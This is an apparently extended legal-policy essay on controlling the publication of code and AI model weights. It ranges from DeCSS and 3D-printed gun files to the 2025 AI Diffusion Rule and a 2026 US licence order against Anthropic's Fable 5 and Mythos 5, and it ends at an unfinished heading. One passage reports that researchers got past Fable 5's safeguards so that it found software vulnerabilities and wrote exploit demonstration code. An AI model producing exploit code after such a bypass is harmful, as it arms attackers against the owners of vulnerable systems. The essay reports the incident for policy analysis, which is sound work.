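A control on publishing the largest models would face weaker commercial opposition than the encryption controls did. In the 1990s American software companies wanted to export strong encryption so that they could sell it abroad. A laboratory that sells hosted access does not need to publish its weights, and a ban on publishing weights could protect it from a free competitor. Companies that release open models, or that rent out the computers to run them, would object, but the industry would be divided.

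Encryption methods were public mathematics that a good programmer anywhere could implement, and a foreign program with a long enough key was as useful as an American one. Models differ in capability, so their foreign availability depends on how close the nearest foreign rival is. The best open models, most of them Chinese, are only months behind the frontier, so controlling an American model that was already a year old would achieve little. Controlling the newest one might protect a short lead, which would last longer if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models.

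Once a model's weights are out, export controls are as easy to evade as they were with PGP, but getting the weights out is harder. Zimmermann was one programmer without funding, and a friend with an internet connection was enough to spread his work. A very large model belongs to a company that the government can identify and that has much to lose by ignoring a licence requirement. Printing the weights as a book would not work either. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each and printed as two characters per byte, would fill more than 600 million pages at 3,000 characters a page. Somebody would have to steal or leak the file, as happened with LLaMA, and would then need powerful hardware to run it.

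The court rulings are the hardest to apply to model weights, because they relied on the fact that programmers read source code, and nobody reads weights that way. Even if a judge did treat weights as speech, *Junger* might help the government more than it did in 2000. Martin asked for proof that a control would reduce a real harm. Officials struggled to show this for encryption programs that foreigners could already download, but they would have a better case for a model that nobody else had matched.

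## Later bans on publishing code: DVD decryption and gun files

The encryption rules of the 1990s restricted exports and affected ordinary publication only because foreigners can read American websites. In 1998 Congress banned people from publishing programs that break the digital locks on films and music, even if only Americans would read them. Nobody could apply for a licence, and the ban still applied after a program had spread across the internet.

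Starting in 2013, federal and state officials also tried to stop people from posting files that let a 3D printer make a gun. Their efforts led to a new paragraph in the EAR's definition of "published" that keeps certain files under export control even when anyone can download them.

### The treaty behind the DVD ban

In December 1996, members of the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, adopted a copyright treaty in Geneva. Article 11 requires each member to provide "adequate legal protection and effective legal remedies" against people who get around the technical measures that protect authors' works (WIPO 1996).

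Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) in 1998 to carry out this treaty. The act forbids breaking a lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. It also forbids anyone to make, import, offer to the public or otherwise "traffic" in technology for breaking such a lock. This second ban applies if the technology's main purpose is to break the lock, if it has little other commercial use, or if the seller markets it for breaking locks.

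The American ban on publishing such programs therefore traces back to an international treaty, although Article 11 doesn't mention publishing or tools. A country could arguably have complied by punishing only the people who broke the locks. Congress had studied digital copying for several years before the treaty and wanted to stop piracy before anyone made a copy. The European Union banned lock-breaking tools in 2001 to implement the same treaty.

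### DeCSS and the hacker magazine

Film studios scrambled their DVDs with a system called CSS. Licensed players held keys that unscrambled the film, and their manufacturers had to keep the keys secret. In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, worked with two people he had met online to extract the keys from a licensed player. He was apparently trying to build a player for the Linux operating system, which had none. The program he wrote, DeCSS, saved an unscrambled copy of a film to the user's hard drive. Johansen posted only the object code, but within months people were also sharing source code versions.

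In November 1999, Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600*, posted an article about DeCSS on the magazine's website and attached the program's source and object code. He later said that leaving out the code would have been like writing a story about a picture without printing the picture. Hundreds of other sites posted the program. Some removed it when the film industry threatened them, and others refused.

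Eight studios sued Corley in January 2000, and Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered him to take down DeCSS that month. Corley removed it but linked to other sites that had it, which he called "electronic civil disobedience". After a trial, Kaplan made the order permanent in August and extended it to links.

Others had already published DeCSS online when Corley posted it. That would have been his best defence under an export rule that exempts public information, but the DMCA has no such exemption, so the earlier publication did not help him.

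### How the appeals court upheld the order

Corley appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, arguing that code deserved the same protection as any other speech. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley* (2001), Judge Jon Newman agreed that code can be speech but still ruled against him.

Newman began by going further than Judge Fletcher had in Bernstein's case, counting object code as speech too. He reasoned that a novel written in ones and zeros would still be a novel, and the evidence showed that experienced programmers can read object code. Instructions count as speech if they convey information a human can understand, even if a computer will carry them out.

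But Newman concluded that code has a functional element as well as a speech element, and that the functional element limits how much protection code gets. Corley had compared code to a blueprint or a recipe. Newman answered that a person must understand and act on those before they achieve anything, whereas a program may need only a click.

This left a gap in the argument, since posting DeCSS did not itself copy any film, and someone else had to choose to use it. Kaplan had argued that the link between publication and harm was unusually close because some people online would certainly use the program, and each of them could pass on perfect copies of both the film and DeCSS. Newman adopted this reasoning. It was a prediction about what strangers would do, and Kaplan had only indirect evidence that DeCSS had led to any piracy.

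Corley argued that the DMCA targeted the content of speech because it singled out writing on one subject, how to get around CSS. Newman replied that the law covered DeCSS only because the program could make a computer decrypt a DVD, not because of anything a human reader might learn from it. He compared this to a ban on skeleton keys that happened to have slogans engraved on them. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike the slogan on a key, what source code explains can't be separated from what it does.

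Newman applied intermediate scrutiny because he thought the law was unrelated to content. The government had a substantial interest in preventing unauthorised access to films. It could have pursued only the people who copied films, but this test did not require it to choose the least restrictive method. Newman also noted that Corley had not suggested any way to share the code's ideas without giving the whole world a working program.

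He didn't ask whether removing DeCSS from one website would reduce piracy when hundreds of others had it. Under the test in *Junger*, the government would have had to show that the restriction reduced the harm directly and materially.

Corley also challenged the ban on linking to DeCSS. Kaplan had worried that website owners would stop linking to other pages in case one of them contained the program. He therefore required clear and convincing evidence that the person responsible for a link knew DeCSS was on the linked page, knew it was unlawful to offer it, and linked to it in order to spread it. Newman upheld the order against Corley but left open whether the test had to be that strict. He rejected Corley's argument that a court must also find an intent to cause harm.

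At the hearing, the judges asked whether a court could forbid a newspaper from printing the addresses of bookshops that sold obscene books. Newman thought the internet was different, because the authorities can close a shop before many customers arrive, while a link gives everyone immediate access. He admitted that he had to choose between "two unattractive alternatives", restricting some communication or tolerating some decryption, and he deferred to Congress's choice.

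Newman mentioned the treaty as the origin of the DMCA but gave it no part in his constitutional reasoning, and he tested the act as he would any other statute.

Corley's position also differed from Bernstein's in a way that favoured the government. Bernstein had to ask an official for permission, whereas the DMCA lets people publish at their own risk until someone sues and persuades a judge. Most of the safeguards that Judge Patel had found missing from the ITAR were therefore present. However, a licensing official can approve publication, while under the DMCA only the copyright owners threatened by a program like DeCSS can authorise its publication, unless one of the act's exceptions applies, such as the one for encryption research.

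### What the order achieved

DeCSS never disappeared. Kaplan acknowledged that it was widely available when he issued the order, and the Second Circuit later acknowledged that it still was. Kaplan hoped his ruling would warn others and encourage respect for copyright. The ruling did not bind anyone in Norway, where courts acquitted Johansen twice in 2003.

A California appeals court reached a different result in 2004 in the case of Andrew Bunner, who had also posted DeCSS. The DVD industry had sued him for revealing a trade secret. The court lifted the order against him because so many people had already published the program that CSS was probably no longer secret. Whether someone could legally publish the same file could therefore depend on whether the law in question took its public availability into account.

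The DMCA was more effective against companies. It kept large American companies from selling an easy way to copy DVDs, though people who knew where to look could still copy them. In 2004 a federal judge in San Francisco ordered 321 Studios to stop selling its DVD copying software, and the company closed within months. In 2009 Judge Patel, who had ruled for Bernstein three times, blocked RealNetworks from selling a program that saved DVDs to a computer.

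The act's ban could not remove programs already online, but it could still discourage people from publishing new work. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* describes how Edward Felten, a professor who had defeated software protecting digital music, faced threats of legal action if he presented his findings. Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, faced criminal charges under the trafficking ban.

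### Hacking tools and the publisher's intent

In 2001 the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the EU, opened the *Convention on Cybercrime* for signature in Budapest. The United States and many other countries outside Europe have joined it. Article 6 requires countries that join to make it a crime to sell, distribute or otherwise make available a program designed or adapted primarily for offences such as breaking into a computer or damaging data. The person must act intentionally and "without right", and must intend that someone use the program to commit such an offence.

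According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report on the treaty, "making available" includes putting a program online and compiling links to it. The drafters argued at length about programs with both lawful and criminal uses. They compromised on the word "primarily", which they expected to exclude most dual-use tools. They had rejected covering only programs designed exclusively for crime, because prosecutors would rarely be able to prove it, and also rejected covering every program and relying on intent alone.

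The intent requirement makes Article 6 much narrower than the DMCA. A security researcher who posts a working attack program so that companies can test their own systems may know that some criminals will download it. But the explanatory report requires direct intent that someone use it for crime, and the treaty expressly protects authorised testing. Corley's journalistic reasons for posting DeCSS did not help him under the DMCA, but they could have decided the case under a rule like Article 6.

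Members can also opt out of all of Article 6 except the part on selling, distributing or making available passwords and access codes. A country can therefore join the treaty and still let people publish hacking programs. Where Article 6 does apply, no one needs permission to publish a program for the first time, and publishing it is a crime only if the publisher intends others to misuse it.

### The Liberator and the Fifth Circuit

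In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company founded by Cody Wilson, posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that anyone with a suitable 3D printer could make. Within days the State Department told the company to remove the files while officials decided whether they were technical data under the ITAR. By then people had downloaded them about 100,000 times, and copies had reached file-sharing sites.

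The company took the files down and asked for a formal decision. After almost two years without one, it sued in May 2015, together with the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. A month later, the State Department published its proposal to require approval before anyone made technical data public.

Defense Distributed asked the courts to let it post its files while the lawsuit continued. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, refused by two votes to one. The majority compared the harm on each side without deciding whether the files were speech. It reasoned that the company would lose its freedom to publish only until the case ended, whereas any files it posted would stay online for good, even if the government won.

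Judge Warren had reasoned similarly about the hydrogen bomb article. The argument favours the government in almost any dispute over a first publication, because a lawsuit nearly always ends but publication can almost never be undone. The argument was weaker for the Liberator, which was already on file-sharing sites, than for the new files the company also wanted to post. Judge Edith Jones dissented, arguing that the State Department was imposing a prior restraint on speech inside the United States. The Supreme Court declined to take the case, according to the docket in CertPool's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al*.

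### The settlement and section 734.7(c)

In the summer of 2018 the State Department settled with the company. It agreed to let the company publish the files, promised to change its rules, and paid almost $40,000 towards the company's legal costs. The files went back online in late July. Washington and several other states sued, and on 31 July Judge Robert Lasnik in Seattle blocked the settlement. He relied mainly on administrative law, finding that the department had probably failed to give Congress the required notice and had not explained why it no longer considered the files dangerous.

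The government tried again in January 2020 with two formal rules. The U.S. Department of State removed many civilian firearms from its munitions list, and the Bureau of Industry and Security took over control of them under the EAR. But the EAR's general exemption for published information could have freed a gun file from control as soon as someone posted it.

BIS therefore added paragraph (c) to section 734.7. In the eCFR's August 2026 version, software or technology stays subject to the EAR if it meets three conditions:

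- It is for producing a firearm, or a firearm's frame or receiver, covered by certain entries on the control list.
- Someone has made it available by posting it on the internet in an electronic format.
- It is "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer, a computer-controlled machine tool or similar equipment that can make the part.

An essay about the Liberator or a printed drawing of it does not meet these conditions, so it can still count as published. BIS made a similar distinction in the 1990s, when it exempted encryption code in books but not on disks. The gun rule fits its purpose better because it depends on whether a machine can use the file immediately.

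The states challenged the new arrangement too, and a judge in Seattle blocked the transfer of gun files to the Commerce Department. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit lifted his order, holding that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the State Department adds to or removes from its munitions list. Judge Richey had relied on the same bar when he ruled against Karn. A Federal Register notice (2021) states that the transfer took full effect on 26 May 2021 and that licence requests should now go to Commerce.

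International Trade Insights' *After 9th Circuit Mandate BIS Formally Assumes Jurisdiction Over 3D Printed Firearms* (2021) explains that posting one of these files counts as releasing it to every country, so the publisher needs a licence from BIS first. The EAR clearly requires permission for the first publication of these files, and also for later publication, even if thousands of copies are already online. Paragraph (c) does not itself define posting as an export, which supports the view that uploading other controlled files would also be an export if no exemption applied.

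The rule also shows how easily BIS can narrow the exemption. It needed one paragraph, and no new law from Congress.

### New Jersey's law and the 2026 ruling

Export controls do not stop Americans from sharing gun files with one another, but New Jersey tried to. In July 2018 its attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed if it kept publishing files for New Jersey residents to use. The company took the files off its website and for a few months mailed them to customers on USB drives. In November the state made it a crime to distribute to anyone in New Jersey, except a licensed manufacturer, digital instructions that may be used to program a 3D printer to make a gun or its parts.

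The company's challenge moved between courts in Texas and New Jersey for years before reaching the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia. In *Defense Distributed; Second Amendment Foundation, Inc. v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), Judge Cheryl Krause rejected the idea that all code is speech. She held that the First Amendment can cover code but does not protect purely functional code. Under her ruling, anyone claiming protection must first show that the particular use of the code expresses or communicates something.

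Krause directed courts to look at the facts of each case: whether the file is source code or object code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it communicates, if anything. A programmer sharing code with another programmer has a better claim than one whose code only instructs a machine.

She criticised the comparison between source code and a musical score that the court in *Junger* had relied on. She wrote that playing music is always expressive, whereas code can make a computer do something that expresses nothing. She also borrowed an example from the law professor Orin Kerr: robbing a bank is a very good way to teach someone how to rob a bank, but nobody has a right to do it.

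The bank example is less convincing than the point about music. A bank robber has already committed the crime, while a person who posts a gun file has not made a gun. Newman had at least tried to explain why publishing DeCSS was closely connected to the harm that followed.

Defense Distributed lost because it did not explain in its complaint which of its files a printer could use or what they communicated. It listed many kinds of file, including some plain text about gun laws, and asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value. The trial judge had offered the company a chance to add details, and it had declined. Krause therefore upheld the dismissal without deciding whether gun files are speech. She acknowledged that design files might not fit neatly into the categories of source and object code.

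A better-prepared publisher could still win under the Third Circuit's ruling, though Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026) presents it as a broad victory for gun control. Bernstein, who gave the court detailed statements about how cryptographers use source code, might well have passed Krause's test. The ruling mainly changes the burden of proof. Publishers in the Third Circuit must now show that their code expresses something before the government has to justify restricting it, whereas under *Junger* they could start from the assumption that source code was speech.

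In its petition to the Supreme Court, Defense Distributed (2026) argues that the appeals courts now disagree about when the First Amendment covers code. According to the docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), New Jersey at first chose not to respond, but the Court asked it to, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November 2026. The justices have not yet decided whether to hear the case. They could take it solely to settle the petition's other question, whether the New Jersey court should have sent the case back to Texas.

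### Gun files that stayed online

The restrictions kept Defense Distributed from offering its files freely on its own website for most of the time between 2013 and 2020. It has since resumed distribution, but it sends files through encrypted transfers and screens its customers. It turns away anyone outside the United States, as well as New Jersey residents who don't have a federal firearms licence.

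Other people kept sharing the files. 3D Printing Industry's *U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security imposes EAR restrictions* found that gun designs seemed as common as ever on file-sharing sites, despite the new rule and efforts by technology companies. Facebook had banned such instructions, and in 2019 a printer manufacturer and an advertising agency spread fake, unusable files to frustrate downloaders. American law also had little effect on designers abroad. In 2020 a man in Germany using the name JStark released plans for the FGC-9, a semi-automatic weapon that rebels in Myanmar later made and used.

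The DVD ban could succeed commercially without removing DeCSS from the internet, because the studios mainly needed to keep copying from becoming easy for ordinary customers. A control on gun files is harder to make effective, because a few dangerous people can do serious harm with an untraceable weapon, and they are more likely than the average DVD owner to search for a file that reputable companies will not give them.

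## The 2025 US rule on model weights and its exemption for open models

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the first export control written for model weights. The rule exempted all published weights, although BIS had already shown, with one paragraph about gun files, that it could keep a file under export control after publication.

The control was part of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt mainly with exports of advanced chips. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it never enforced.

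### What ECCN 4E091 covered

The rule added an entry to the control list, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, which covered the weights of any model trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. This threshold is nearly five times Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, and China's 2026 draft controls also use it.

Exporters needed a licence to send these weights to any country, including allies. BIS would presume approval for eighteen friendly countries and territories, among them Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and presume refusal for everywhere else. A licence exception also let companies based in the United States or those eighteen places receive weights without a licence if they followed set security measures. The exception covered these companies' sites elsewhere too, except in Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. An American laboratory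 could therefore have kept its weights in its own data centre in Brazil, but would almost certainly have failed to get a licence to send them to a Brazilian company.

BIS also claimed authority over weights that foreign developers trained abroad on advanced chips subject to American controls. It put no new restrictions on hosted access, and it let American companies' employees work with controlled weights regardless of nationality.

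BIS chose training compute as a "reasonable proxy" for what a model can do, and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations because developers had already stored models trained with less compute all over the world, and foreign companies offered similar ones. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

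### Counting the operations

A technical note explained how to count training operations. In a simple network, each piece of training data takes about two operations per weight in the forward pass and four more in the backward pass, when the computer works out how to adjust the weights. The total is therefore six times the number of weights times the number of pieces of data. A model with a trillion weights that trains on 17 trillion pieces of text uses 1.02 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, just enough to need a licence. The total included later fine-tuning but not data collection.

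BIS foresaw that a developer might train a small model on the output of a large one. If more than a tenth of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations used to produce that data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it. Suppose a laboratory used 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train a new model, mostly on the output of a closed model that had taken 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> to train. The new model would count as at least 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and need a licence. If the laboratory used an equally large open model instead, it would leave out the 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> and probably stay well below the threshold.

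### The exclusion for published weights

A note to the entry stated that 4E091 did not control weights that "have been 'published'" under section 734.7(a), meaning that the public can get them and pass them on without restriction. The note began "In accordance with § 734.7", so BIS presented the exclusion as a consequence of the existing rules rather than a special exemption for open models. The note also kept the uncertainties in the definition of "published", such as whether it covers weights whose licences bar some users.

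The note's wording leaves the usual doubt about whether the exemption covers first publication. On the narrow reading it does not, so a laboratory would have needed a licence to upload a model above the threshold. It would almost certainly not have got one, because people in China could have downloaded the model.

BIS's explanation of the rule in the Federal Register supports the wide reading. BIS wrote that the benefits of allowing open weights "to be published without a license" outweighed the risks. This wording refers to the act of publishing and is much clearer than anything in section 734.7. A court would probably give the explanation weight when interpreting an ambiguous note, although the explanation is not part of the regulation.

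In the same passage, BIS said it had reached this conclusion "for now", after weighing costs and benefits. This suggests it believed that it could require a licence for publication if the balance changed, which is a risk for open developers. BIS would have had no reason to weigh costs and benefits if section 734.7 already excluded first publication from its control, though it could have amended the section, as it did for gun files.

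### The floating floor

A second note also exempted some closed models from control. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model's weights if a better model was free to download. In its explanation, it therefore said it would exempt closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model".

The note itself used a different test, based on the number of operations needed, using the most efficient published methods, to train a model as capable as the best open one. Capability was measured by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. Closed models trained with fewer operations than this number were not controlled. The number could rise as open models improved, and BIS added that it should not fall when training methods became more efficient.

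An exporter could rely on guidance from BIS or on any technical opinions that the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy had published. Otherwise, it could ask BIS to classify the model.

The rule also had a provision for companies that trained an open model further and kept the resulting weights closed. Those weights were not controlled unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations or 25% of the floor, whichever was higher. BIS's explanation gives the first figure as 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, but the binding text is the note on the control list, which gives 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The larger figure also makes more sense because it is exactly 25% of 10<sup>26</sup>.

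### An open model with 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations

If the most capable open model was trained with 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the best published methods would need the same amount of training to match it, the floor is 4 × 10<sup>26</sup>. A company can then add up to 10<sup>26</sup> operations to an open model without bringing the result under control.

| Closed model | Total operations | Under 4E091 |
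|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 0.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Never controlled |
| Trained from scratch | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Leaves control, as it is below the floor |
| Trained from scratch | 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Still controlled |
| New open model plus 0.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 4.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Not controlled, as the extra training is under 25% of the floor |
| New open model plus 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 5.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Controlled |

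If the developer trained its model wastefully, and published methods could match it with 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, that lower number becomes the floor. The closed model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations then remains subject to export controls. So does the derived model with 0.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> extra operations, because the allowance shrinks to 0.625 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

This design handles efficient open models poorly. An open model might take only 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train but outperform an older closed model trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Assuming the open developer had published its methods, the floor would be at most 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so the older model would still need a licence even though anyone could download a better one. BIS had promised to compare models by what they could do, but the note used training operations as the measure.

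### Why BIS spared open weights

BIS drew on an inquiry by NTIA, another part of the Commerce Department. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had asked for a study of open models, and in July 2024 the department published NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024). According to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the inquiry used a "marginal risk analysis". It considered only the risks that open weights add beyond those that AI poses in any form. For example, if a closed chatbot or a search engine already gives out dangerous instructions, publishing weights that provide the same instructions adds little risk.

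NTIA concluded that the government should not restrict open weights but should monitor them for new risks. That advice was about the models of mid-2024 and left the government free to act later.

Six months later, BIS gave similar reasons for exempting open models. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones, partly because developers of closed models had better methods that they kept secret. It also said that open weights benefit small research groups working on safety and on defences against cyberattacks, small companies that had built many of the leading translation applications, and governments and independent researchers who want to examine a model's risks for themselves. Hardly anyone outside the developer can use a closed model's weights, except its business partners and people who steal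 them, so BIS thought controlling those weights would do the public little harm.

If open models became much stronger, they would still benefit researchers and small companies, but the judgement about risk would no longer hold. That judgement depended on open models staying well behind closed ones, and the best open models are now only a few months behind.

### Escaping control by publishing

Critics objected that any developer could escape the rule by publishing its weights. Even a Chinese developer that had trained a model on American chips could do so.

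Publishing weights to avoid applying for a licence was not realistic for most closed laboratories. A company that has spent heavily on training and earns its money from hosted access would lose much of its advantage by giving the weights away. The exemption mattered more to developers who were happy to publish anyway, because they could ignore the control altogether.

A better defence of the exemption is that BIS mainly wanted to stop people from stealing secret weights or passing them on, and published weights are not secret. That aim is why it imposed security conditions on companies that stored weights abroad. But BIS also justified the control with the example of a terrorist organisation that obtained an advanced model's weights and kept the model's full abilities permanently. Publication would give the same organisation the same abilities without a theft. On that reasoning, the exemption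 was defensible only while open models were too weak to be very dangerous, and the rule set no capability level at which the exemption would end.

If a developer anywhere in the world published the weights of a much stronger model, the rule's floating floor would rise, and BIS would also lose control over closed models below it. This resembles foreign availability, which the government had refused to accept in the 1990s as a reason to decontrol encryption software. BIS wrote a version of that principle into the 2025 rule, but it counted only open models and ignored foreign closed models that customers could buy.

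### A rescission that took eighteen months

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule and would replace it. The announcement did not itself remove the rule from the Code of Federal Regulations. Around the middle of 2026, the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) noted that BIS had still not removed it but was not enforcing it. Another law firm, Baker McKenzie, had taken the announcement to mean that 4E091 had "effectively been removed".

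BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it in mid-March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The published plan for that rule was to rescind "portions" of the 2025 changes.

On 12 May 2026, GAO, which audits the government for Congress, decided that Commerce's announcement that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule "remains legally in effect". A laboratory that sent controlled weights abroad without a licence during this period was therefore relying on the government's assurance that it would not enforce the rule, similar to the assurances on which Bernstein's lawsuit had ended.

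The formal repeal seems to have come in November 2026. Gayed (2026), in the investment newsletter article *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, reports that BIS rescinded the rule and exempted American companies from new chip controls in five countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new regulation took effect on 19 November. It restores the earlier licence requirements for advanced chips and extends them to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. It also requires a licence for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China and other countries under an American arms embargo.

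These controls cover hardware and access to it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), does not mention model weights. A complete repeal of the 2025 rule would have removed 4E091, and BIS has announced no replacement compute threshold. Without their own entry on the control list, even closed weights can be exported to most countries without a licence, unless Commerce singles out a particular developer, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026.

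## The US order against Anthropic's models and the 2026 dispute over open weights

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its two newest models. Neither model was on the control list, and customers used both over the internet without receiving the weights. Anthropic shut the models down worldwide within hours, and the department lifted the requirement eighteen days later.

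The order concerned hosted models, but it also showed a gap in the rules for open ones. The regulation the department relied on covers only items subject to the EAR. If Anthropic had posted the same model's weights for anyone to download, the order would probably not have applied to them.

### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners, who could use it to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

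The department's letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It was an is-informed letter, which lets BIS impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and in private. The requirement covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding but said the company would comply.

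Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the flaw was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the bypass could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The tested models included Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot, a Chinese company known for its open models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if the result is right, the order kept foreigners from a capability they could easily get elsewhere.

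On 26 June Lutnick partly relented. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that a second letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions and their foreign employees. The letter also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement, but did not mention Fable 5. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. Officials were therefore already influencing releases without a formal order.

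Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick had reserved the right to change the licence requirements again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

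### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited a statute and a regulation. The statute, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. In a letter of 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives asked whether the department had followed the statute's process of consulting other agencies and notifying the public before treating the models as an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

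The regulation, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports because of an unacceptable risk of "military-intelligence" use. It concerns a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick applied it to every foreign person in the world. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave him some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide requirement on this ground unprecedented.

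BIS had used is-informed letters before, mostly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. In those cases the exporter knew what it was shipping and to whom. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that such letters often came before broader public restrictions.

The government could argue that a worldwide rule was necessary because Anthropic couldn't tell an ordinary customer in France from a Chinese intelligence officer using a French address, though an American customer can pass on an answer just as easily as a French one. Officials also worried that Mythos 5 had reached a partner too close to China, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company, but the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. In testimony reported by S&P Global, Under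 Secretary Kessler of BIS said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of the model's "dissemination" and that another part of the Commerce Department carried out such assessments.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Even a valid licence requirement has no effect unless there is an export, and Anthropic's customers received only answers to their questions.

BIS had addressed similar services in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* quotes one, which found that software is not exported when customers use it "in the cloud, without downloading it". The opinions dealt with particular facts and set no general rule, but cloud companies had relied on them for years, and they were still on BIS's website in June.

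In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) takes the bill as a sign that existing law did not already cover such use. That inference is reasonable but not decisive, since Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power an agency already claims.

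The argument against the order is particularly strong for foreigners in the United States. Giving them something counts as a deemed export only if it releases technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites BIS's 2016 statement that potential access to technology is not itself a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Fable 5's users never see its weights, architecture or source code.

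The government might reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review counters that the deemed export rule leaves out object code, even though a programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it with a lot of work. By the same reasoning, a model's answer shouldn't count as a release of the model just because distillation is possible.

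Under another theory, which Rozenshtein raises, the export is the model's answers. The EAR's definition of technology covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, and controlled items include some tools for cyberattacks. A model that wrote part of such a tool for a foreign customer might therefore have exported controlled technology. This theory avoids the problem of release because the customer plainly receives the answer. But it would justify blocking dangerous answers, not barring foreigners from using Fable 5 for harmless tasks such as translating a menu. Lutnick's letter named the models rather than particular outputs, and it did not identify any controlled item that the models helped people make. Rozenshtein thinks a ban on all foreign access would depend on showing that Anthropic's filters did not work.

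The order had a firmer basis when applied to Anthropic's foreign engineers who worked directly with the weights, because that access is probably a release of technology. But Rozenshtein warned that restricting these engineers could exclude some of the people needed to fix the flaw.

### A public service with private weights

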